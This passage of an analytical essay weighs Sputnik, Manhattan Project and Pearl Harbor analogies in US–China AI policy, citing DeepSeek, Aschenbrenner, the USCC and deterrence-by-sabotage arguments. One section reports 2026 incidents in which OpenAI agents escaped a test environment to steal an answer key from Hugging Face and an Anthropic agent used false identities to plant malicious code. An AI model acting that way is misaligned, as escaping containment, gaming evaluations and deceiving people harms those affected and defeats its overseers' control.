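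The sceptics questioned what the low cost showed. DeepSeek had reportedly trained V3 for $5.6 million, compared with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Huw Roberts notes in the RUSI commentary that the smaller figure excludes hardware, staff and experiments. The economist Sebastien Laye, in The Hill's *No, DeepSeek isn’t America’s AI Sputnik moment*, adds that DeepSeek had reproduced existing models more cheaply, without creating anything fundamentally new. In 1957, by contrast, Soviet engineers had no American satellite to imitate. But a cheaper imitation can still win customers, so Laye's point weakens the Sputnik comparison more than the case for worrying about DeepSeek.

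They also disagreed about American export controls. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia had made less powerful so that it could sell it in China under the rules of the time. The United States banned those sales in October 2023. The Diplomat's article treats DeepSeek's success with such chips as a sign that export controls no longer hold back Chinese AI. Roberts replies that DeepSeek bought its chips before the ban, so its success is weak evidence about the stricter rules. Roberts adds that the company's founder called access to chips its biggest challenge.

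The evidence as of January 2025 favored Roberts in this exchange. The controls have since done less than their supporters hoped. Laye predicted that stricter rules would put China several years behind, but at the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are only months behind. This is an imperfect test of the prediction, because smugglers brought banned chips into China and the Trump administration allowed the sale of some less advanced ones.

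The free release of R1's weights could support either side. The Diplomat's article compares an AI model to a phone operating system, on which other people build applications, and argues that free Chinese models will extend China's influence in countries that want good AI at low cost. Roberts and Laye emphasise that American companies can use the same models to improve their own. Both can happen at once, and the Sputnik comparison doesn't help to decide which matters more.

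Laye's article denied that the United States was behind as it had been in 1957, but still called for a new "Apollo Program for AI" and urged Americans to embrace "this new Sputnik moment". Some of these proposals, such as more research and better-trained workers, may be good ideas, but they need a justification other than the Sputnik comparison. A later article in American Affairs says that policymakers and business commentators widely used the phrase "Sputnik moment" about DeepSeek, and that they overstated its technical advances.

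### The test in 2026

*China's Sputnik moment* (Siskind, 2026), an opinion article published in July, applied the comparison to AI models "trained in China by an adversary". The title refers to a shock delivered by China, whereas people who called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment meant a shock to China. Siskind's description is about the developers and their values, so it would apply equally to a Chinese model that was years behind.

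How far behind the Chinese models are depends on what one measures. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) compared scores on a range of tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis. The best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked only at cybersecurity and found a wider gap.

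OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched it with R1 about four months later. That gap is between two particular models, whereas Raschka's figure comes from many test scores, so the two are only roughly comparable and do not show that China has gained a month. They do suggest that Chinese models were already close behind American ones in January 2025 and have stayed there.

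Here is how the three cases do on Allen's test.

| Case | Country supposedly shocked | Size of the gap | Was that country behind? | Did the event reveal that AI was critical? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | China | 17 against 33 on Ding's index in 2018 | Yes | In part; officials were already planning for AI, but the match drew military attention to it |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | United States | R1 matched o1 after about four months | No, but its lead was shorter than many people had thought | No; OpenAI and its partners had just announced a $500 billion data-centre project |
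| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | United States | About three months overall; six to seven months for open-weight models in cybersecurity | No overall, but yes in downloadable models | No |

AlphaGo comes closest to passing the test, although many people who now use the comparison are thinking of the United States. The main surprise of R1 was that the American lead was months rather than years. That mattered especially to anyone who had planned to use a long lead to test new models carefully before releasing them. But the United States was still ahead, so calling R1 a Sputnik moment ignores the first half of the test.

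A new model is now almost certain to fail the second half of the test. In 1957 many Americans had given little thought to satellites, but by 2025 governments and investors had been calling AI a critical technology for years, so another impressive model could hardly reveal AI's importance to them.

Downloadable models are the one category in which China led the United States. Raschka found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the closed models, so China was ahead by roughly three months. An accurate Sputnik comparison in late 2026 could start with that lead. The natural remedy would be better American open-weight models, a much narrower request than those the comparison is usually used to support.

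### A launch and a gradual spread

Sputnik was a single event, and Americans could watch the satellite cross the night sky and pick up its signals by radio. It was clear which country had launched it. A gap between AI models is an estimate that changes with every release and depends on which tests are used. If Chinese companies stay about three months behind, each of their strong new models will match one that Americans recently considered the best in the world. Commentators could then announce a new Sputnik moment several times a year while the same country stayed ahead.

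Sputnik was also of little use to anyone in the United States, whereas an American company can download a Chinese model the day it is released and put it into a product. The capability then spreads in both countries, so it becomes hard to say which of them has it. Roberts sees wider everyday use of AI as one of two ways China could overtake the United States, and judged in early 2025 that China was already ahead in installing robots, building "smart cities" and adding generative AI to business processes. Unlike Sputnik, these advances have no launch date.

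Roberts also describes a possible future event that would be much more like 1957. Chinese scientists, funded by national and city governments, are exploring other approaches to advanced AI, including systems modelled on the brain, while American companies have concentrated on making models larger. If one of those approaches suddenly produced something that no American company could match, the United States would be behind in a technology whose importance it had underestimated, which would meet both halves of Allen's test.

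## Manhattan Project comparisons

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. The New Yorker reported the episode in 2026. *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that intelligence agencies found no evidence that the Chinese project existed. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer.

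Altman cited a Chinese project much as Einstein's 1939 letter had cited German uranium research. The German research was real, but the closest thing to the project Altman described was China's national AI plan of July 2017, which was mainly about industry.

### A forecast of government control

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, uses the Manhattan Project comparison to forecast that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expects AI models to improve until something frightens officials in Washington, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons. He predicts that scientists, executives and officials will then agree that superintelligence is close. The leading companies will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power,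 and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner bases the timing of his forecast on the history of the bomb. After Einstein's letter, the government formed a uranium committee that did little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. In 1941 the committee ignored a British report that a bomb was feasible, and the full-scale effort didn't begin until December. If AI follows the same pattern, the government's inaction in 2024 was no evidence against the forecast. But we would also expect inaction if no project were ever coming, so the precedent doesn't help much in deciding whether to believe Aschenbrenner. As of December 2026, the leading AI companies are still separate and competing for customers, although the forecast's deadline has not passed.

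Aschenbrenner calls his forecast of a government project descriptive, but he also argues that such a project is the only sane option. He says that private laboratories cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that the head of a start-up should not control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He also argues that competing companies may be unwilling to delay a training run by three months when safety tests give unclear results.

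In the new project Aschenbrenner describes, companies could take part through contracts or a joint venture, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do in defence, and later sell civilian products. During the war, Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the bomb, so he suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials this time. Allies would join, as Britain did in 1943, and other countries would receive peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

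*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether AGI will be a single thing like a bomb. AGI could instead be "intelligence on tap", an ingredient in thousands of products. A government could then keep its own weapons secret without controlling the whole AI industry, as it does with most military technology. This objection is good if the danger lies in what armies build with AI, but weaker if a model is dangerous by itself, for example because anyone could use it to break into power grids.

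People in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before the essay brought the idea into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could secure one.

### The commission's first recommendation

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) recommended that Congress create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report.

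The commission wanted Congress to allow multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to have the Defense Department give AI supplies a "DX rating". The policy analyst Dean Ball explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that this rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sells, and for transformers, computing services and anything else the project needed, but would not let it seize private property.

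The commission's definition of AGI has two parts. Such a system must at least equal people in every kind of thinking, and it must also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only equalled people would meet the first criterion but not the second, so the project's managers could not be sure when they had finished. The wording also seems to have been hasty. MeriTalk's report on the release quoted the verb as "usurp", while the commission's published summary has "surpass".

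One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the almost 800-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only where it recommended racing to build it. Lovely also found elementary mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and a description of OpenAI as a model. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the report as saying that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, but that covers many technologies and is not evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

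Lovely did not claim to know that China had no such programme. The commissioners had received classified briefings and can put sensitive findings in a classified annex, so they may have had evidence they could not publish. However, the two commissioners Axios interviewed in early 2025 did not defend the proposal by appealing to such evidence. Michael Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to be the first mover. He had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that China was further ahead than they had thought.

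This is a reason to prepare for surprises, but it would justify a US crash programme whether or not intelligence agencies found a Chinese project, since they might have missed one. The Manhattan Project's scientists also had poor intelligence, but they at least knew that a German programme had begun.

When asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks and said it would be better for the American government to have the technology than for the Chinese government to have it. That comparison doesn't address loss of control, because a system that escapes human control doesn't belong to either government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice-chair, was more worried about complacency while China surged ahead.

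Kuiken had a better answer about how the project would work. He said that the Manhattan Project and Apollo both relied on contracts with industry, and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. The historical point is fair, since the chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford. But Ball points out that the report did not say who would lead the project, whether the companies would merge, whether their many foreign employees could work on it, or whether the public could use the result. He suspected that some commissioners had inserted the recommendation to test the reaction to it. Kuiken's account of proposing the idea to the other commissioners fits this, though it doesn't show that they took the idea lightly.

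There is no sign that Congress has established the programme. Congress was busy with a budget bill when Axios spoke to the commissioners. The executive branch has since launched the Genesis Mission, but that programme uses AI for science.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would do almost the opposite of what the commission wanted. It would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and would pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The ban would cover AGI as the commission defines it, which must surpass the sharpest minds at every task. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill came amid calls from industry and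 government for a pause, but it has little chance in a Republican Congress.

### What the money would add

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, put its peak at 0.4 per cent of American output. That would have been roughly $900 million in 1944, the project's most expensive year, when output was about $225 billion. In 2025, when output was about $30.5 trillion, the same share was about $122 billion.

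Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) gives the 2026 capital spending plans of four American technology companies. Here are those plans as shares of the same $30.5 trillion.

| Spending | Amount at today's scale | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA, peak of the Apollo programme | $244 billion | 0.8% |
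| Amazon, 2026 | about $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | up to $205 billion | 0.7% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | about $170 billion | 0.6% |
| Meta, 2026 | up to $145 billion | 0.5% |
| The four companies together, 2026 | about $740 billion | 2.4% |

In a single year, the companies together plan to spend about six times the share of economic output that the Manhattan Project took in its peak year, and each company alone would exceed that peak. The whole project cost about 0.9 per cent of one year's output, less than half the share the companies plan to spend in a single year.

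The comparison is rough because the modern money is private, companies spend it around the world, and some of it goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. American output in 2026 is also somewhat higher than $30.5 trillion, which lowers the shares a little. But even if only a sixth of the $740 billion went to AI in the United States, it would still match the wartime peak as a share of output.

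AI spending is therefore already "on the scale of the Manhattan Project", as an article in Project Syndicate urged after DeepSeek's release, and it grew to that level quickly. Aschenbrenner had put the peak cost of the Manhattan and Apollo projects at about $100 billion a year in today's terms. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* compared this with the yearly commitments to Stargate, a single private data-centre project, and said that ten times as much was probably possible. The four companies' plans for 2026 already amount to about three-quarters of that higher figure, if one counts everything they build.

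If money is no longer scarce, people who call for a new Manhattan Project must want other features of the original, such as central command, secrecy and a single goal. Berg and Ho's calculations help to show what central command could achieve. They imagine a project that spends $244 billion a year for three years, four-fifths of it on hardware, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by 30 per cent a year. If the project then ran its chips for 100 days at 40 per cent of their capacity, it could train a model with almost 6,000 times as much computation as GPT-4. Projecting from Nvidia's sales gives a higher result. Berg and Ho settle on about 10,000 times GPT-4's training computation by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

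Berg and Ho estimate that about one of those two years would come just from pooling the computers that rival companies already own. The largest project would then have four or five times as much computing power. The government could also use its priority powers to get electricity, much as the Manhattan Project used a priority rating to get materials. The biggest training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and they think that gas-fired plants planned for 2027 could supply it.

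A government project could speed up AI considerably, by about two years, but not by the decades people may imagine when they think of the atomic bomb. Berg and Ho say they are not recommending such a project. Their estimate also leaves out the time researchers need for smaller trial runs, which could use up much of the gain.

Secrecy would be harder than in 1942, because a cluster that uses more electricity than New York is difficult to hide and customers would notice if the companies' best models disappeared. The Manhattan Project could also confirm that it had reached its single goal by exploding a bomb, while the commission's definition of AGI provides no such test.

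### Objections to a state project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a government project to build superintelligence would provoke the attack it was meant to make impossible. They picture a compound in the American desert where the government sends AI chips and top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese citizens. Satellites could easily find it. China would fear both the project's success, because the United States could then dictate terms, and its failure, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten everyone. Chinese leaders would therefore try to stop the project before it was finished.

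Rival states could start with spying, then have insiders tamper with the model, launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They believe it already exists, and that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence should therefore expect a rival to sabotage its work.

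Hendrycks and colleagues say that if the United States buried the data centres, construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. The cost looks less prohibitive now that four companies plan to spend $740 billion in a year. The delay is a bigger obstacle, because the project's purpose is to be first. Burying the computers also wouldn't protect them from hackers or disloyal employees.

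*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions held by people who want to race to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. It would have to arrive as a sudden leap, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and be able to overcome other countries' nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments understand this advantage and care most about their own survival.

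If both assumptions are true, a nuclear-armed rival should see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might risk a limited attack to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but this contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's size probably rules this out. Or the rival might expect to win the race, in which case an American victory is far from certain.

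The same assumptions create two further dangers. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also overwhelm the country that built it, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if the builders kept control, the few people in charge would gain so much power at home that American democracy might not survive. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would be safer if they agreed not to build superintelligence and could check that the other was complying.

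A supporter of the project can avoid this argument by denying that superintelligence would be decisive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses the work of the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think espionage would make any lead short. But if either view is right, being first matters much less, and the supporter also loses the strongest reason for a crash programme. Kuiken wants the United States to be the first mover but doesn't explain whether the commission thinks AGI would be decisive.

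The objections also apply to what companies are doing now. If China would sabotage a government laboratory because it might build superintelligence, it would have the same reason to sabotage a private one. A government project would be more alarming because it would openly seek dominance and concentrate the work in one place, which would also make it easier to attack. Aschenbrenner would reply that a government could at least defend the project, while leaving the work to companies with poor security lets China steal the models. This is the best argument for government involvement, but it supports improving security at the existing companies at least as well as it supports merging them.

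Deterrence by sabotage requires states to judge which AI projects are dangerous, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is much harder to count than missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong. A government could therefore bomb a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous project until it was too late. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help states tell threatening projects from ordinary services.

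They disagree with Katzke and Futerman about a negotiated halt, which they think would be ineffective without verification because armies want the abilities it would forbid. Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because they think a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024. Companies that hope to build superintelligence now sell earlier versions of it to the public, so an inspector in one of their data centres might have trouble telling which kind of work the chips were doing.

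Aschenbrenner shares Katzke and Futerman's worry about too much power in too few hands but reaches the opposite conclusion. He trusts courts, the constitution and the military chain of command more than company boards. The nuclear example only partly supports this. Government control gave the bomb one owner instead of many possible ones, but Gibbons explains that an American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some members of Congress have tried to limit it.

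The United States could also lose. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel as saying that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and gather its chips there, but has not yet chosen to. If an American project persuaded China to centralise its own work, the United States might have given up its advantage of having several strong companies with different ideas.

Even winning the race might not bring lasting safety. People who cite the Manhattan Project as a success usually leave out what happened after 1945. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* notes that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two.

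### The "Oppenheimer moment"

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. After the war he helped write an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and in 1949 he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Writers can therefore cite him as an example of both building a weapon and trying to restrain one.

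Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, called the arrival of AI weapons "our Oppenheimer moment" in a New York Times essay in July 2023, a few days after the release of Christopher Nolan's film about Oppenheimer. He argued that the United States should build these weapons because its adversaries would not pause. Karp had a commercial interest in this argument because Palantir had defence contracts. Helberg, who said that China was racing towards AGI, has advised Karp.

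Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used the phrase for the opposite purpose in April 2024. At a Vienna conference on weapons that can select and attack targets without human control, he called for international rules before they spread, so that people would still decide who lives and dies.

Karp and Schallenberg were talking about much the same weapons, and both thought little time was left, but they disagreed about whether other countries would accept limits. Oppenheimer's life can't settle that question, because the proposal for international control failed and nobody knows whether a different one would have succeeded. Karp needs evidence about what China and Russia would do, while Schallenberg needs a way to check that both countries are following the rules.

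Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton set a limit of three in a million. Calculations put the danger below that, and the test went ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay near Compton's limit, and fear that governments in a race would accept a risk of more than ten per cent. Compton could rely on calculations from known physics, but nobody can yet calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence. A government that adopted his limit today therefore could not show that its project met it.

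## Pearl Harbor comparisons and warnings of surprise attack

In 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US Defense Secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a computer attack that would cause deaths and physical destruction and would "paralyze and shock the nation". The phrase was already about twenty years old, and it has been in use much longer than any comparison between Pearl Harbor and AI. People who now warn of AI-enabled cyberattacks describe most of the same dangers.

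### The cyber Pearl Harbor

In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) used content and rhetorical analysis to trace the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" through American public debate from 1991 to 2016. They found that it kept largely the same meaning, a physical catastrophe caused by an attack on infrastructure such as the power grid. Government officials did most to spread the fear, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically, even though the officials often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack.

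Jeremy Straub's *Defining, Evaluating, Preparing for and Responding to a Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2021) disputes that the phrase has a stable meaning. It cites a 1998 article by a sceptic, George Smith, about an "electronic Pearl Harbor" of nationwide blackouts, dead telephones and a looted treasury, but that sounds very much like a catastrophe through infrastructure. Other examples fit Lawson and Middleton's account less well. The scholar James Wirtz imagined a weaker country using a cyberattack to disable American forces while its own army seized what it wanted. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) used the phrase for North Korea's hack of Sony, which aimed to stop the release of a film. The phrase seems to have had a core meaning that officials sometimes stretched.

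During the 2016 presidential election, Russian hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails but caused no physical damage. Lawson and Middleton argue that years of preparing for a physical catastrophe had left the country focused on the wrong threat. In an article for the military news site C4ISRNET, they quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, who said the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line" by concentrating on infrastructure. The phrase refers to the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

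The comparison did reach military planners. US Cyber Command sponsored a collection of analogies by Goldman, Arquilla and colleagues that includes two chapters on the cyber Pearl Harbor. But months before the Russian operation, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat, and the Russians succeeded anyway. The fixation on infrastructure may have drawn attention away from other threats, but the United States might have missed this one for different reasons, for example because the agencies guarding power stations were not responsible for a political party's email.

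Officials who gave these warnings can reply that the catastrophe never came because the warnings worked. Lawson's earlier essay *Beyond Cyber-Doom* concedes that tales of disaster "seem to have paid off", because the government created a White House cybersecurity coordinator and Cyber Command. Perhaps these bodies prevented the attack or discouraged anyone from trying.

This reply is hard to test, because we would expect no catastrophe whether the warnings worked or exaggerated the danger. One could look at sectors where the warnings did little. In Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, former NSA director Paul Nakasone mentions water and food as examples of less protected infrastructure. If good defences were all that held attackers back, attackers should have turned to these weaker targets, but they have not yet caused a national catastrophe there. That counts somewhat against the reply, though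 foreign governments may have feared retaliation, and defenders often keep foiled attacks secret.

Russian cyberattacks caused two blackouts in Ukraine, so the danger is real. But Straub quotes Lawson and Middleton's judgement that such attacks had done little to shape the wider conflict.

### Pearl Harbor and 9/11 in warnings about AI

Direct comparisons between AI and Pearl Harbor are rare. The clearest is in The Patriot Post's opinion article *85 Years After Pearl Harbor, Are We Ready for an AI-Assisted Cyberattack?*, published on 8 December 2026, the day after the attack's anniversary. It asks how long hospitals, water systems and military bases could keep running if an enemy used AI to help knock out power and communications. Hearing transcripts and commission reports may contain more examples, but Pearl Harbor seems to be a much less popular comparison than the Manhattan Project, as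 in the Energy Secretary's "Manhattan Project 2", or Sputnik, which drew many comparisons after DeepSeek.

The scenario behind the phrase is much more common than the phrase itself. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* imagines mass power cuts in 2030, with dead phone lines, bank customers unable to get their money, and hospitals running out of backup power. Smith's 1998 list was almost the same. AI makes such an attack easier to carry out, so the scenario may be more realistic now, but its age is a reason to ask what new evidence supports it.

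Some of the wording is as fatalistic as before. A House Homeland Security subcommittee scheduled a hearing titled *Not If, But When* for 10 December. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, testimony to the House Oversight Committee, Leiserson (2026) asked Congress to help Americans "weather the coming storm".

Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, thinks the government is repeating with AI a mistake it made before the attacks of 11 September 2001 (*Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Oman Observer, August 2026). Before the attacks, one memo had flagged suspicious students at Arizona flight schools, and other intelligence showed that two known Al Qaeda operatives had entered the country. Nobody put these facts together, which the official inquiry called a "failure of imagination".

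Easterly proposes a council of AI companies and intelligence officials that would meet weekly to examine incidents and near misses and consider the most dangerous plausible explanation for each. It would send a classified assessment to one senior White House official, who could order more tests or an emergency response. Unlike the usual warning of a cyber Pearl Harbor, this proposal does not depend on catastrophe being certain or even likely.

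The article also cites the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown as disasters that followed ignored warnings, all of which turned out to be right. Judging how much attention a typical warning deserves would also require counting the warnings that came to nothing, and a council that looked for the most dangerous explanation every week would probably produce many. Easterly accepts that some warnings do not justify drastic action, and the council's assessments would include evidence against each scenario. Including that evidence would help if the official who received the assessments was willing to take no action in most weeks.

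In *Analogical Reasoning and Cyber Security*, Betz and Stevens (2013) describe the use of Pearl Harbor and 9/11 to "add urgency" as threat inflation. This criticism is fair to Panetta's comparison but less so to Easterly's, because she uses 9/11 to explain how a specific procedure might fail and how to change it. Easterly also told Axios that an AI-enabled attack would more likely be "a quiet evolution of familiar tactics" than something dramatically new.

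### How officials described the events of 2026

Officials had real events to describe in 2026. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that could find software flaws on its own, caused alarm in Washington. *Former national cyber director* (Walden, 2026) said in its headline that the model could hack nearly anything. *Cyber Briefing* (ThreatBeat, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance told the heads of the largest AI companies that such models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. In June an international alliance of intelligence agencies said that AI models able to overwhelm government and business defences were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*).

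That summer, AI models broke into real computer systems while companies were testing them. OpenAI's agents got out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to steal an answer key. Easterly reports that they carried out more than 17,000 actions there and that OpenAI took several days to realise that its own agents were responsible. An Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software, using false identities to trick someone into running it. According to Easterly, none of these incidents did serious harm.

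Politicians described the break-ins as escapes and crimes. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says that OpenAI's models "went rogue" and that a person who did the same would have committed a felony. An escape is the keeper's fault, so describing the break-ins this way supports regulating the company, whereas comparing them to a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor would direct attention to a foreign enemy. The politicians' description suited the facts, because no foreign enemy was involved.

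In November, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for a national effort on cyber defence. They wrote that American defences "are not keeping pace" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Their reason was that AI can find and exploit a flaw quickly, but organisations may need weeks or months to test and install the repair.

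On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office warned in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry and government to upgrade "expeditiously". The historical event they mentioned was the Industrial Revolution, which suggests a great economic change rather than an enemy attack.

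The NSA was blunter in a separate notice that day to the operators of classified and military networks. It warned of a "significant threat" and told them to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports the agency's explanation that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. This makes the two statements easier to reconcile, because a secret that must last for twenty years can need better protection today even if nobody can break the existing encryption yet.

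Many people took the government's encryption warnings to be more alarming than they were. Elon Musk wrote that older protocols were "no longer secure", and the price of bitcoin fell. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, points out that the warnings did not say older protocols were insecure. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the upgrade a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they also wanted businesses to move quickly.

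Lawson and Middleton had found officials spreading fear and the press passing it on. In December, however, officials were fairly restrained, and the panic came from some of their audience. The government's secrecy contributed to it, because the joint statement did not identify the affected methods. Segal blames AI hype and social media, while Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, puts more weight on the lack of solid information. Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade that would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline.

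No American official appears to have compared either episode to Pearl Harbor. Straub's method helps to assess how well the comparison would have fitted by separating the attacker's goal, the event itself and its effect on the public, since a modern case may resemble 1941 in only one of these.

| | Pearl Harbor, 1941 | AI test break-ins, summer 2026 | Cryptography findings, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
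| Goal | To shock Americans out of fighting, according to the political scientist John Mueller | No hostile state; OpenAI's agents were after an answer key | No attacker; AI companies reported the weaknesses |
| Event | A deadly surprise attack | Real intrusions that surprised even OpenAI, without serious harm | No publicly known attack |
| Effect | The country united behind a war | Calls for regulation and a kill switch | Faster upgrades, and some panic |

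The break-ins resemble the Pearl Harbor attack mainly because they were a surprise. The cryptography findings hardly resemble it, because American companies gave warning before any attack. Wartime codebreaking would be a closer parallel to the findings, since a country may not notice for years that an enemy has broken its codes.

### Preparing for an attack and striking first

Anyone who expects another Pearl Harbor has good reason to improve warning systems and prepare for damage. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026) calls for civil defence plans to mobilise and protect citizens, and for stronger protection of critical industries. DiMolfetta's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) reports that in July members of Congress rehearsed their response to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure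 during a crisis over Taiwan. Much of this preparation is useful whoever the attacker is. For example, enough backup power makes a hospital safer from attacks by China, criminals or a runaway AI agent, and also from storms.

*Beyond Cyber-Doom* warns that disaster stories can also lead to the wrong preparations, with too much central and military control. Lawson draws on research into past disasters to argue that infrastructure failure is unlikely to make society collapse. In CSIS's scenario, by contrast, Americans panic and "chaos ensues". If Lawson is right, governments should give local people the means to cope and worry less about controlling them.

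The comparison can also be used to justify striking first. Suppose a government thinks a surprise attack would do 100 units of damage, while a war it started would do 40 and prevent the attack. Striking first then does less expected damage if the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. Someone who believes another Pearl Harbor is inevitable puts the chance near 100 per cent. A rival that understands this reasoning will fear a first strike and have more reason to launch one itself. The sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect between competing superintelligence projects follows similar logic.

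Straub's account of 1941 is a good argument against acting this way. Japan struck first, but the damage to the US fleet was largely repairable, and the attack united Americans behind the war that destroyed Japan's empire. A government also needs to know whom to strike, but the attacker in CSIS's scenario is unidentified.

AI could make mistaken first strikes more likely. The Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) warns that AI could cause more false alarms in early-warning systems and make countries less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country that doubts it could retaliate has more reason to act on an uncertain alarm. In spring 2026, the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that this "almost started a war" (quoted in Ruberry, *Experts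 warn of AI warfare risk*, 2026). Better warning systems therefore help only if people check the warnings before acting.

### A disaster that prompts regulation

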